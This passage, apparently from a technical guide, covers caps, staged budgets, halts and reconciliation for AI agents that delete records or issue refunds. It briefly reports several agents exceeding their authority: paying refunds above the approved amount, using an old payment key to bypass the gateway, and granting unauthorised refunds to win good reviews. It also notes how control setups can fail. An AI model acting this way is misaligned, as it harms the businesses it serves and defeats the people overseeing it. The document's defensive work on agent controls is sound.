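A large price fall may also be a correct response to bad news. Winkelmann (2025) describes a trade-off in which simple halt rules are transparent but do harm when they keep prices from reflecting such news. Chen therefore recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly instead of relying on the price alone. Similarly, an agent that suddenly deletes thousands of files may be faulty or may be doing what someone asked. A person can often find out which by looking at the request, whereas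 no single trader can say what the right price is.

The way exchanges reopen is a more useful model for agents than the length of the halt. Exchanges reopen with an auction, in which they collect orders and work out a price before executing any of them. After a halt, an agent could likewise submit its next 50 actions to the gateway, which would record them without carrying them out. If 40 of them would delete files from a folder that should be kept, the operator could see this before any files are deleted.

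Since October 2020, US futures exchanges have reopened trading in S&P 500 futures five minutes before shares can resume after a halt. This gives share traders a first indication of prices. The equivalent for an agent is to run the corrected version on a test copy of the live system before putting it back into use, although the copy may not contain whatever caused the fault.

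## Setting caps that let legitimate bursts through

The right cap depends on how much the agent normally does, which can vary greatly between tasks.

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, show how expensive a tight cap can be. They gave agents 50 long tasks modelled on the procedures of a payments company. Without a cap, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 43.3% of its runs. They then calculated how many of the same runs would have succeeded under a cap on tool calls, set as a multiple of the number in a correct reference solution:

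| Cap on tool calls | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times the reference | 0.7% |
| 1.5 times the reference | 6.7% |
| Twice the reference | 26.7% |
| No cap | 43.3% |

An agent that knew about the cap might have made fewer calls, so these figures may overstate the loss. The cap also counted every call. The agent averaged 191 calls per run, compared with 112 in the reference solutions, but the extra calls were database queries and document searches. The agent made slightly fewer calls that carried out business operations (27, compared with 29). A cap on business operations alone would probably have stopped far fewer good runs.

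### From a log to an enforced cap

GitLab, which hosts software projects, wanted a way to test its rate limits before enforcing them. GitLab's *Create dry-run mode for Rack::Attack* gives the reason: badly chosen limits could cause a new wave of incidents, as affected customers asked for help with changing them. For an agent, the procedure could be:

1. Record ordinary work. For each session, save the task type, the model and the number of actions of each kind, along with the busiest minute, hour and day.
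2. Look through the largest sessions. A faulty one that counts as normal will raise the cap.
3. Replay the log against the proposed cap. Lithic's *Analytics and Observability* describes the same method for payment cards, where customers can test a spending rule on past transactions before they put it into force.
4. Run the cap on live work in a mode that logs but doesn't block.
5. Read every session that the cap would have stopped, and decide whether it was legitimate.
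6. Enforce the cap for that task type, and keep the option of going back to logging.

AWS's AgentCore gateway has a log-only mode that, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, evaluates a rule against every request without affecting any of them and counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic when choosing a threshold. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current work. But a cap set far too high, such as ten million deletions, would also produce a count of zero, so the operator also needs to check that a deliberately faulty agent on a test system trips the cap.

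Counting sessions is better than counting refusals, because log-only mode lets a session continue after it exceeds the cap. With a proposed cap of 100, a session that deletes 5,000 files one at a time would log 4,900 refusals, but enforcement would have produced one false trip. The log also can't show how the agent would have reacted to the first refusal.

A log-only cap gives no protection while it is being tested, so a looser cap should stay in force. In an example from GitLab's *Refine rule action semantics*, the system logs users who make more than 5 requests a minute but blocks only those who make more than 20.

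A set-up mistake can also switch off the enforced cap. AgentCore has one log-only setting for single rules and another for the whole set, and choosing the second by accident stops every rule from blocking anything. GitLab's *[Spec 13] Fix* describes a defect with a similar effect. The program stopped at the first rule that matched a request, so a log-only rule placed ahead of a blocking rule kept the blocking rule from running. GitLab had no log-only rules in production at the time. An operator can check that the enforced cap still works by deliberately exceeding it during the trial.

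When the new cap stops a session, the log won't include how much that session would have needed, so recalculating the cap from completed sessions alone will set it too low. The log should therefore record the size of each refused request, and the final total if someone approves the rest of the job.

### Bursts and rare peaks

Suppose an agent deletes 20 expired records a day, but 1,400 on the last day of the month. Over a 30-day month, it averages 66 deletions a day. A cap of three times that average, 198 a day, would block the month-end job, yet on any other day it would let a faulty agent delete about ten times the normal number.

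The 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the records stay at or below, is 20 here, so a cap set there would block the month-end job, as would one based on the average. The solution is to treat the two jobs as separate task types, with a cap of perhaps 50 for the daily job and 2,000 for the monthly one. The scheduler, not the agent, should set the task type.

A cap that allows for rare peaks has to be based on a long record of sessions. Only about one session in 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile, so a smaller sample is almost useless for estimating it. An agent that runs 20 sessions a day needs 50 days to collect 1,000, and even then the estimate depends on one or two sessions. The record also has to cover the busy periods, and 1,000 sessions from the spring don't include work on the year-end accounts. If people or an older program did that work last year, their logs are a better basis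 for the cap than a large multiple of the agent's usage in quiet months.

The longest runs can also get longer while typical ones stay the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. A 25-minute limit set in September to stop about one run in a thousand would have stopped a larger share by January.

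A cap needs a new trial when the model changes. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash had the same success rate as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but averaged only 118 calls. A cap that suited GLM-5.3-Flash would have stopped many good runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Most trips are false

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day under a cap at the 99.9th percentile of legitimate work. The cap stops about 10 legitimate sessions a day. If one session in 50,000 runs away, and runaway sessions always trip the cap, there is also one real fault every five days, or 0.2 a day. Real faults then make up 0.2 of 10.2 trips, or about 2%. Moving the cap changes this share:

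| Percentile | Legitimate sessions stopped per day | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 100 | 0.2% |
| 99.9th | 10 | 2% |
| 99.99th | 1 | 17% |
| 99.999th | 0.1 | 67% |

The higher caps also let a runaway session do more damage before it stops, and may miss some faults altogether.

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test that correctly clears 99.9% of healthy donations would still produce 13,900 false alarms a year, compared with an expected 3.7 true positives. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

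Reviewing the 10.2 trips at 15 minutes each would take someone about two and a half hours a day. A reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 98% of the time but would release every runaway agent.

Research on other alarms suggests that many people would do this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly and less often. In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

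*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers who used default alarm settings with 15 whose settings had been fitted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and a higher response rate. Fitting an agent's caps to each task type could help in a similar way, although the study was small and concerned hospital equipment.

A cap stops the agent even if nobody reads the message, but the danger is that a reviewer will carelessly let the agent continue. Each release should therefore allow a specific amount of further work, such as 300 more deletions, and leave the cap on. The reviewer should also see which records the agent wants to change.

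Trips on reversible actions can wait for office hours, so the person on call only has to handle trips on irreversible ones. These may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API appeared irreversible, though Claude did the classification, and the share will be higher for an agent that mostly sends emails or payments.

### Comparing the costs

The percentile by itself doesn't show whether a cap is worth its false trips. Raising a cap from c₁ to c₂ is worthwhile on average if the saving in blocked work is greater than the extra damage:

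**n × F > r × (c₂ − c₁) × L**

Here n is the number of legitimate sessions per day that the higher cap would no longer stop, F is the cost of one false trip, r is the number of runaway sessions per day, and L is the loss from one wrong action. The formula assumes that every runaway session continues until it reaches the cap.

Take the same 10,000 sessions a day, with 0.2 runaways and a cost of $20 for each false trip. One agent adds labels to support tickets, and removing a wrong label costs 2 cents. Another permanently deletes customer records, and each wrong deletion costs $50. To keep the comparison simple, both have the same pattern of use:

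| Increase in the cap | Sessions no longer stopped per day | Saving per day | Extra damage per day, labels | Extra damage per day, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 60 | $1,200 | $0.40 | $1,000 |
| 200 to 500 | 30 | $600 | $1.20 | $3,000 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 7 | $140 | $2 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | $40 | $4 | $10,000 |

Every increase in the label cap is worthwhile, so it should be at least 2,000. The deletion cap should be 200, since only the first increase is worthwhile.

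At that cap, one runaway session can destroy $10,000 worth of records. If the company can't absorb a loss of that size, the cap has to be lower, regardless of the averages. A lower cap also makes sense if false trips are cheap to resolve. If a reviewer could clear one for $5, raising the deletion cap from 100 to 200 would save only $300 a day and add $1,000 in damage.

The rate of runaways is usually the least certain number. If one session in 50,000 runs away, a company with 100 sessions a day would wait 500 days on average to see one, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a higher rate. With ten times as many runaways, the last increase in the label cap would just break even, but even the first increase in the deletion cap would cost far more than it saved. It is safer to assume a high rate for costly irreversible actions.

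The same comparison applies to stopping an agent that predicts its own failure. Lin and colleagues tested this and saved 28% to 64% of the model tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 1,000 runs cost $1 each and 400 of them fail. Even with the largest saving and the smallest drop in success, stopping early would save only about $256 and lose 16 completed tasks, which is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than $16.

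### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose releasing an agent's budget of model tokens in stages, much like the milestones that Zhang and colleagues tested. A trusted program, called the host, divides each task into subtasks and controls the money:

1. The agent receives a budget for a subtask. It can plan freely within the subtask but can't add new ones.
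2. A gateway handles every call and, before each model call, reserves the most model tokens that the call could use.
3. When the agent finishes, the host checks the result in the company's own records, for example in the status of an order.
4. If the result is correct, the host unlocks the subtasks that depend on it, each with its own budget.
5. If the agent runs out of budget or gets stuck, the host can restart it from the last verified point. It can do this up to three times per task, using a reserve of 10% of the total budget.

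The host grants each subtask's budget only once, and nothing refills the reserve. An agent can't get more by restarting, changing its plan or taking a new name.

Chen and colleagues set the budgets from normal runs. For each training task, they find the most model tokens any subtask used, then take the 95th percentile of those maximums across tasks. They add a correction based on how far this estimate missed on held-out tasks, plus a 2% margin.

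A subtask's budget needs room for the tokens its calls reserve, which can be more than they use. Suppose the first two calls use 10,000 and 20,000 model tokens, and the third reserves 46,000 but uses 30,000. The subtask has used 60,000 in total, but a budget below 76,000 would have blocked the third call.

The tests used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for businesses such as airlines and phone companies. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the budget controls. Without an attack, the controls made little difference overall:

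| Model | Success without controls | Success with controls | Change in model tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% | 76% | +0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 86% | −1.4% |

Results for single businesses varied more. With Qwen, success fell from 69% to 64% on retail tasks and rose from 90% to 100% on airline tasks. The test had only 39 retail and 20 airline tasks, so each change amounts to about two tasks.

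The benefit of the controls depended on the type of attack. When a tool returned an extremely long result, the Qwen agent used 913,000 model tokens per task without controls, and the controls reduced this by 77%. When the attack used repeated false error messages, they reduced token use by only 5%. The worst result for task success came when an attacker inserted up to four long messages per task. The controls reduced token use by 22.5%, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without them.

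Under the three types of attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve for restarts and 21% to 31% without it. Cutting the agent off at a calibrated budget without allowing a restart would have stopped many tasks that it could still finish.

The evidence comes from 127 test tasks, and the method doesn't guarantee that any particular share of legitimate work will fit its budget. The correction also needs enough normal runs. With the airline's 23 training tasks, it depends entirely on the single task that exceeded the estimate by the most. The design assumes that nobody can tamper with the host or bypass the gateway.

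The budget also limits model tokens, not damage. A separate limit allows 400 tool calls per task, but those calls could still delete many records. An operator could release deletions in the same way as tokens. An agent clearing ten folders might get 200 deletions for the first folder, and 200 more only after a program confirms that every file on a list of important files still exists.

### Ways to admit a burst

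Suppose an agent has a cap of 200 deletions a day and a month-end job that needs 1,400:

| Method | How the job gets through | Effect on the worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored permits | It uses permits saved on quiet days | Up to 1,400 deletions at once, on any day when the store is full |
| Queue | It deletes 200 a day for seven days | None |
| Priorities | It goes ahead of less urgent work | None |
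| Temporary increase | It gets a higher cap for one night | Higher for that job on that night |

Stored permits, as in a token bucket, suit short, unpredictable bursts of low-risk actions. They are a poor choice for permanent deletions, because an agent that goes wrong when the store is full could use all the permits at once.

A queue is safest when the work has no deadline. Priorities help when several jobs share a limit large enough for the urgent ones. Here, the job needs seven times the daily cap, so running it first would not be enough. As with task types, a trusted program has to assign the priorities.

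A temporary increase in the cap is usually best for a large, predictable job with costly actions. FINRA found that some brokers raised credit limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or failed to make sure the old limit returned. It recommends a set process for requesting, approving and documenting increases, and regular checks on any program that restores the old limit.

For the month-end job, the increase might allow 1,500 deletions, only from the table of expired records and only between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. The gateway should check the expiry time at each request, so that the increase ends even if nobody remembers to revoke it. A person can approve a schedule of these increases in advance.

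### Why caps drift upwards

People notice a cap when it blocks them. Hardly anyone complains that a cap is too high until an agent goes wrong, so almost every request is for an increase. If an operator starts with a cap of 200 deletions per session and doubles it after each of five complaints, the cap reaches 6,400. At $50 per wrong deletion, the worst loss from one session grows from $10,000 to $320,000.

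FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes a broker that gave a client a credit limit of several billion dollars. The client's average daily use was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, roughly one ten-thousandth of the limit.

Exceptions build up in a similar way. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in sets of security detection rules. An exclusion can be worse than a higher cap because it may leave the cases it covers with no limit.

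Caps that a program recalculates from recent use can drift upward without anyone complaining. If use and the cap rise by 10% a month, the cap triples in a year. AWS's minimum for spend limits can push a cap up in the same way, because it takes the previous month's spending into account. A program can propose an increase, but a person should approve it.

A few habits make drift easier to control:

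- Record the worst loss next to each cap, so that anyone asked to raise it from 200 to 400 can see that the loss would double.
- Give each permanent increase an owner, a reason and a date on which it ends unless the owner renews it.
- Compare each cap with the largest legitimate session since the last review, and lower it if the gap is large and no rare peak explains it.
- Have a second person read a sample of the reasons that reviewers gave for releasing stopped work, as FINRA recommends for orders that trip a soft limit.

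Brokers must review their controls at least once a year. For agents, a review every three months is more reasonable, because the longest stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in about that time.

A lower cap needs a log-only trial too. If the cap has reached 6,400 records and the largest legitimate session since the last review deleted 900, the operator could try a cap of 1,800. The existing cap stays in force while the system logs what the new one would stop. The trial should include at least one month-end.

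## A worked set of limits for one group of agents

Suppose an online shop has 20 agents that answer complaints and issue refunds. A gateway blocks any refund above $200. Each agent can issue 30 refunds in a burst and then two a minute. In rehearsals, the slowest halt took 15 minutes from the first bad refund to the last one that took effect.

If all 20 agents go wrong together and pay the largest refund as fast as they can, the loss bound gives these results:

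| Limits in force | Calculation | Refunds | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for each agent | 20 × (30 + 2 × 15) | 1,200 | $240,000 |
| Plus a shared limit of 100, then 10 a minute | 100 + 10 × 15 | 250 | $50,000 |
| Plus an hourly ceiling of $30,000 | $30,000 + 20 × $200 | 170 at $200 each | $34,000 |

The shared limit works only if all 20 agents use the same counter. Amazon's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes per-user limits, which would not restrict the group if each refund request carried a different customer's identity.

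The last row includes $4,000 above the ceiling because the gateway counts only completed refunds, and each agent may have one more in progress. The gateway could avoid this by reserving the money first, as Khan does for model calls. Reservations work better for refunds than for model calls because the exact amount is available in advance, so the gateway never has to reserve too much.

The ceiling needs a sliding window of 60 minutes. If it reset on the hour, a fault that began at 11:50 could bring the loss back up to $50,000.

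At full speed, the agents reach the ceiling after five minutes, well before the halt. The halt is still necessary because the agents can issue refunds again as earlier ones drop out of the 60-minute window. Without the halt, the group could lose about $720,000 a day.

### A legitimate busy period

A courier loses a van-load of parcels, and 60 customers need refunds within five minutes. The set lets them through:

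| Limit | Needed in five minutes | Allowed in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 3 refunds | 40 refunds |
| Shared | 60 refunds | 150 refunds |
| Hourly ceiling | At most $12,000 | $30,000 |

The allowances are based on full buckets and no payments by the group in the past hour. If the group has already paid more than $18,000, some of the 60 cases may have to wait. The work also has to be spread across the agents, because one agent would need 15 minutes to handle all 60 cases.

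### Four failures

| Failure | What limits the loss | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a fast loop | Its own limit | $12,000 |
| A single refund of $20,000 | The $200 cap | Nothing |
| A payment key that avoids the gateway | Nothing in the set | Every payment the key can refund |
| A wrong $20 refund every minute | Nothing in the set | $864,000 in 30 days |

**A fast loop.** The $12,000 figure applies only if the agent keeps finding new orders to refund. A loop on a single order ends sooner. Stripe's *Create a refund* says that the payment company returns an error if a refund exceeds what is left on the original charge. If a customer is due $20 back on a $100 order, the agent can make four wrong refunds after the right one.

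Such a loop may begin with a lost confirmation, and an idempotency key does not always prevent it. According to *Refund order payment*, a page in the documentation of the payment service Fungies, repeating a full refund returns an error even with the key. An agent might conclude from the error that the customer hasn't been paid and try another method, so the harness should look up the first refund before allowing a second attempt.

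The refund cap has to be enforced outside the model. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six models on a refund that was too large for the agent to approve. With no limit enforced outside the model, the agents paid it in 54 of 60 trials. With an enforced cap of $500, no refund above the cap went through, but the agents still made nine inappropriate smaller refunds. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells the access control system, and they tested a simulation of it.

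An agent could also refund a $1,000 order in five payments of $200. Stripe allows several refunds on one charge as long as their total doesn't exceed the original amount (*Refund and cancel payments*). The gateway should therefore apply the $200 cap to the total refunded on each order and send any refund that would exceed it to a person.

**A credential that bypasses the gateway.** An agent that finds an old payment key can call Stripe directly, as the PocketOS agent did with its hosting provider. None of the shop's limits then apply, including the $200 cap. If the key can still refund $3 million in customer payments, V is $3 million. Halting the agents at the gateway doesn't block these calls, so someone has to revoke the key at Stripe.

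The shop can detect this by comparing Stripe's list of refunds with the gateway's log, since any refund missing from the log bypassed the gateway. But an agent issuing five refunds a second, averaging $60 each, would pay out $90,000 in the five minutes between comparisons, so it is better to find and revoke old keys beforehand.

Suppose one agent makes a slow error, misreading the returns policy and paying a wrong $20 refund every minute. It stays below its own limit of two refunds a minute and uses a tenth of the shared refill rate, and its refunds count for only $1,200 an hour toward a ceiling of $30,000. After 28 hours and 20 minutes, it has cost the shop $34,000, the most that the fast failure could cost. After 30 days, it has made 43,200 wrong refunds.

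The $34,000 figure is based on a halt after 15 minutes. A slow error doesn't trigger a halt, so it can cost 25 times as much as the worst fast one.

Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a similar case from a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, in which a customer service agent granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. The summary doesn't give the amount refunded or how long it took anyone to notice.

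### Catching the slow error

A daily limit would help in some cases. If the group normally makes 1,000 refunds a day and the limit is 1,500, a wrong refund every minute would trip it on the first day. A wrong refund every three minutes would bring the daily total to 1,480, which is under the limit, and would cost $288,000 in 30 days.

Reconciliation, which means checking refunds against other records, works better because it looks for refunds that have no justification, however slowly they arrive. It is a standard accounting control, and Becker's *The GAO Green Book* lists it alongside approvals and the separation of duties. For the refund agents, it could work like this:

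1. Every hour, a program downloads the list of refunds from Stripe. It doesn't rely on the agents' own log.
2. It matches each refund to an order and adds up everything refunded on that order.
3. It looks for a record that justifies the refund, such as a scanned return or a courier's report of a lost parcel. The agents must not be able to create or edit these records.
4. It counts the refunds without such a record and halts the group if there are more than 10 in an hour or 100 in a day.

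If 5% of genuine refunds have no record, the program normally finds about two such refunds an hour. The slow error adds 60 an hour, so the first full hour trips the halt and the shop loses about $1,200. If the agent made only five wrong refunds an hour, the hourly count would be about seven, the halt would not trip, and the shop would lose $72,000 in 30 days. The daily threshold of 100 catches this error because the daily count reaches about 170.

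Step 3 matters more than matching refunds to orders. The refunds that bought good reviews probably went to real customers for real orders, so a program that checked only the order and the price would have accepted them.

Checking the records before each payment would prevent most of the loss. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) gives priority to controls that prevent errors. An earlier draft, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, lists risk factors for improper payments, including relying on recipients to confirm their own eligibility and having no data to check it. Both apply to an agent that pays refunds on the customer's word.

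If the check ran at the gateway, a person would have to decide on the 50 genuine refunds a day that have no record, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. The shop could instead require the check only for refunds above, say, $50 and rely on hourly reconciliation for smaller ones.

Goodwill refunds may never have a matching record, so a person should read a random sample of them. If 1% are wrong, a daily sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one wrong refund. The shop would take five or six days on average to find the first, which is acceptable for an error that costs $200 a day but not for one that costs $28,800.

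### The four-part budget

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that run networks and IT systems. It proposes a budget with four parts. When any part runs out, the agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its change.

| Part | What it limits | Equivalent in the refund set |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The total cost of the calls, which can have different weights | A limit on refunds, but none on looking up orders |
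| Model tokens | The text the model reads and writes | None |
| Time | How long the task takes | None, since the 15 minutes measures how long a halt takes |
| Risk | The probability that a change breaks a rule | None, since the caps limit the amount of money instead |

The comparison shows that the refund limits would not stop an agent that makes no refunds from searching order records all night at the shop's expense. Limiting each complaint to 40 tool calls, $1 of model tokens and ten minutes would prevent this.

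The first three parts would not catch the slow error, because they apply to one task at a time and each wrong refund is a short, cheap task. The risk part could catch it in principle. For a proposed change, it requires:

**Pr(the change breaks a rule) ≤ ε**

With ε at 1%, the group could expect about ten wrong refunds in 1,000. During the slow error, 1,440 of each day's 2,440 refunds are wrong, or 59%. Bilal and colleagues require an independent check to measure the share of wrong refunds, and they don't let the model choose ε. Reconciliation can provide this measurement, but only after the refunds have been paid.

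A risk limit can't replace the limits on money. If 1% of 1,000 daily refunds are wrong, the shop loses $200 a day when each refund is $20 and $2,000 a day when each is $200.

The four-part budget is a proposal with no test results of its own. Bilal and colleagues give a procedure for enforcing it, but none of the studies they reviewed had tried that procedure. None of the 13 operational systems in their survey had been tested on the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and undoing it. Bilal and colleagues also point out that the procedure may never end if an agent can keep producing empty plans, because the counters advance only when the agent calls a tool. To avoid this, the shop should also count every call to the model.

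One of their stopping rules is particularly useful for refunds. The agent stops if required evidence is missing, so a refund without a return record would go to a person before payment.

### Checklist for judging another organisation's limits

A written policy or a feature list is weak evidence that a limit works. *Concordat* (2026) describes a program for coordinating agents that tracks budgets in model tokens, tool calls and dollars. One early version kept running after the dollar budget ran out. It also accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed −$50 to a sub-agent would have increased its own budget by $50. A buyer who read only that the program had dollar budgets would have missed both faults, which the next version fixed.

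Certificates can help if they cover the limits in question. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the audit for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes tests for unsafe tool calls and an independent review of the evidence. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative run by one small company. The test results are worth requesting as well as the certificate.

The amount of evidence should depend on what the agents may do. For agents that only read data, Bilal and colleagues ask mainly for a record of what they consulted. For agents that make changes, they add a plan for undoing each change, a signed record and a period of observation afterwards. The following questions are for agents that make changes or payments:

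| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How much can the agents lose before a halt takes effect? | The calculation, with the longest stopping time measured in the payment provider's or database's own log |
| Do the limits hold when all the agents act at once? | A test with a shared budget too small for all of them |
| Does each limit refuse actions or only send an alert? | Logs of test actions just above the limit, and of one with a negative amount |
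| Can an agent avoid the gateway? | A list of working keys and their permissions, and a direct call that failed |
| What happens if the counter breaks? | The result of a test with the counter disconnected |
| Who can raise a limit? | The history of changes, with names, reasons and end dates |
| Does the halt work at night? | The date and result of the last rehearsal by the person on call |
| How often do the limits stop legitimate work? | The number of trips in the last three months, and how many were false |
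| What would catch a slow error? | Last month's reconciliation, including the unmatched items and what staff did about them |
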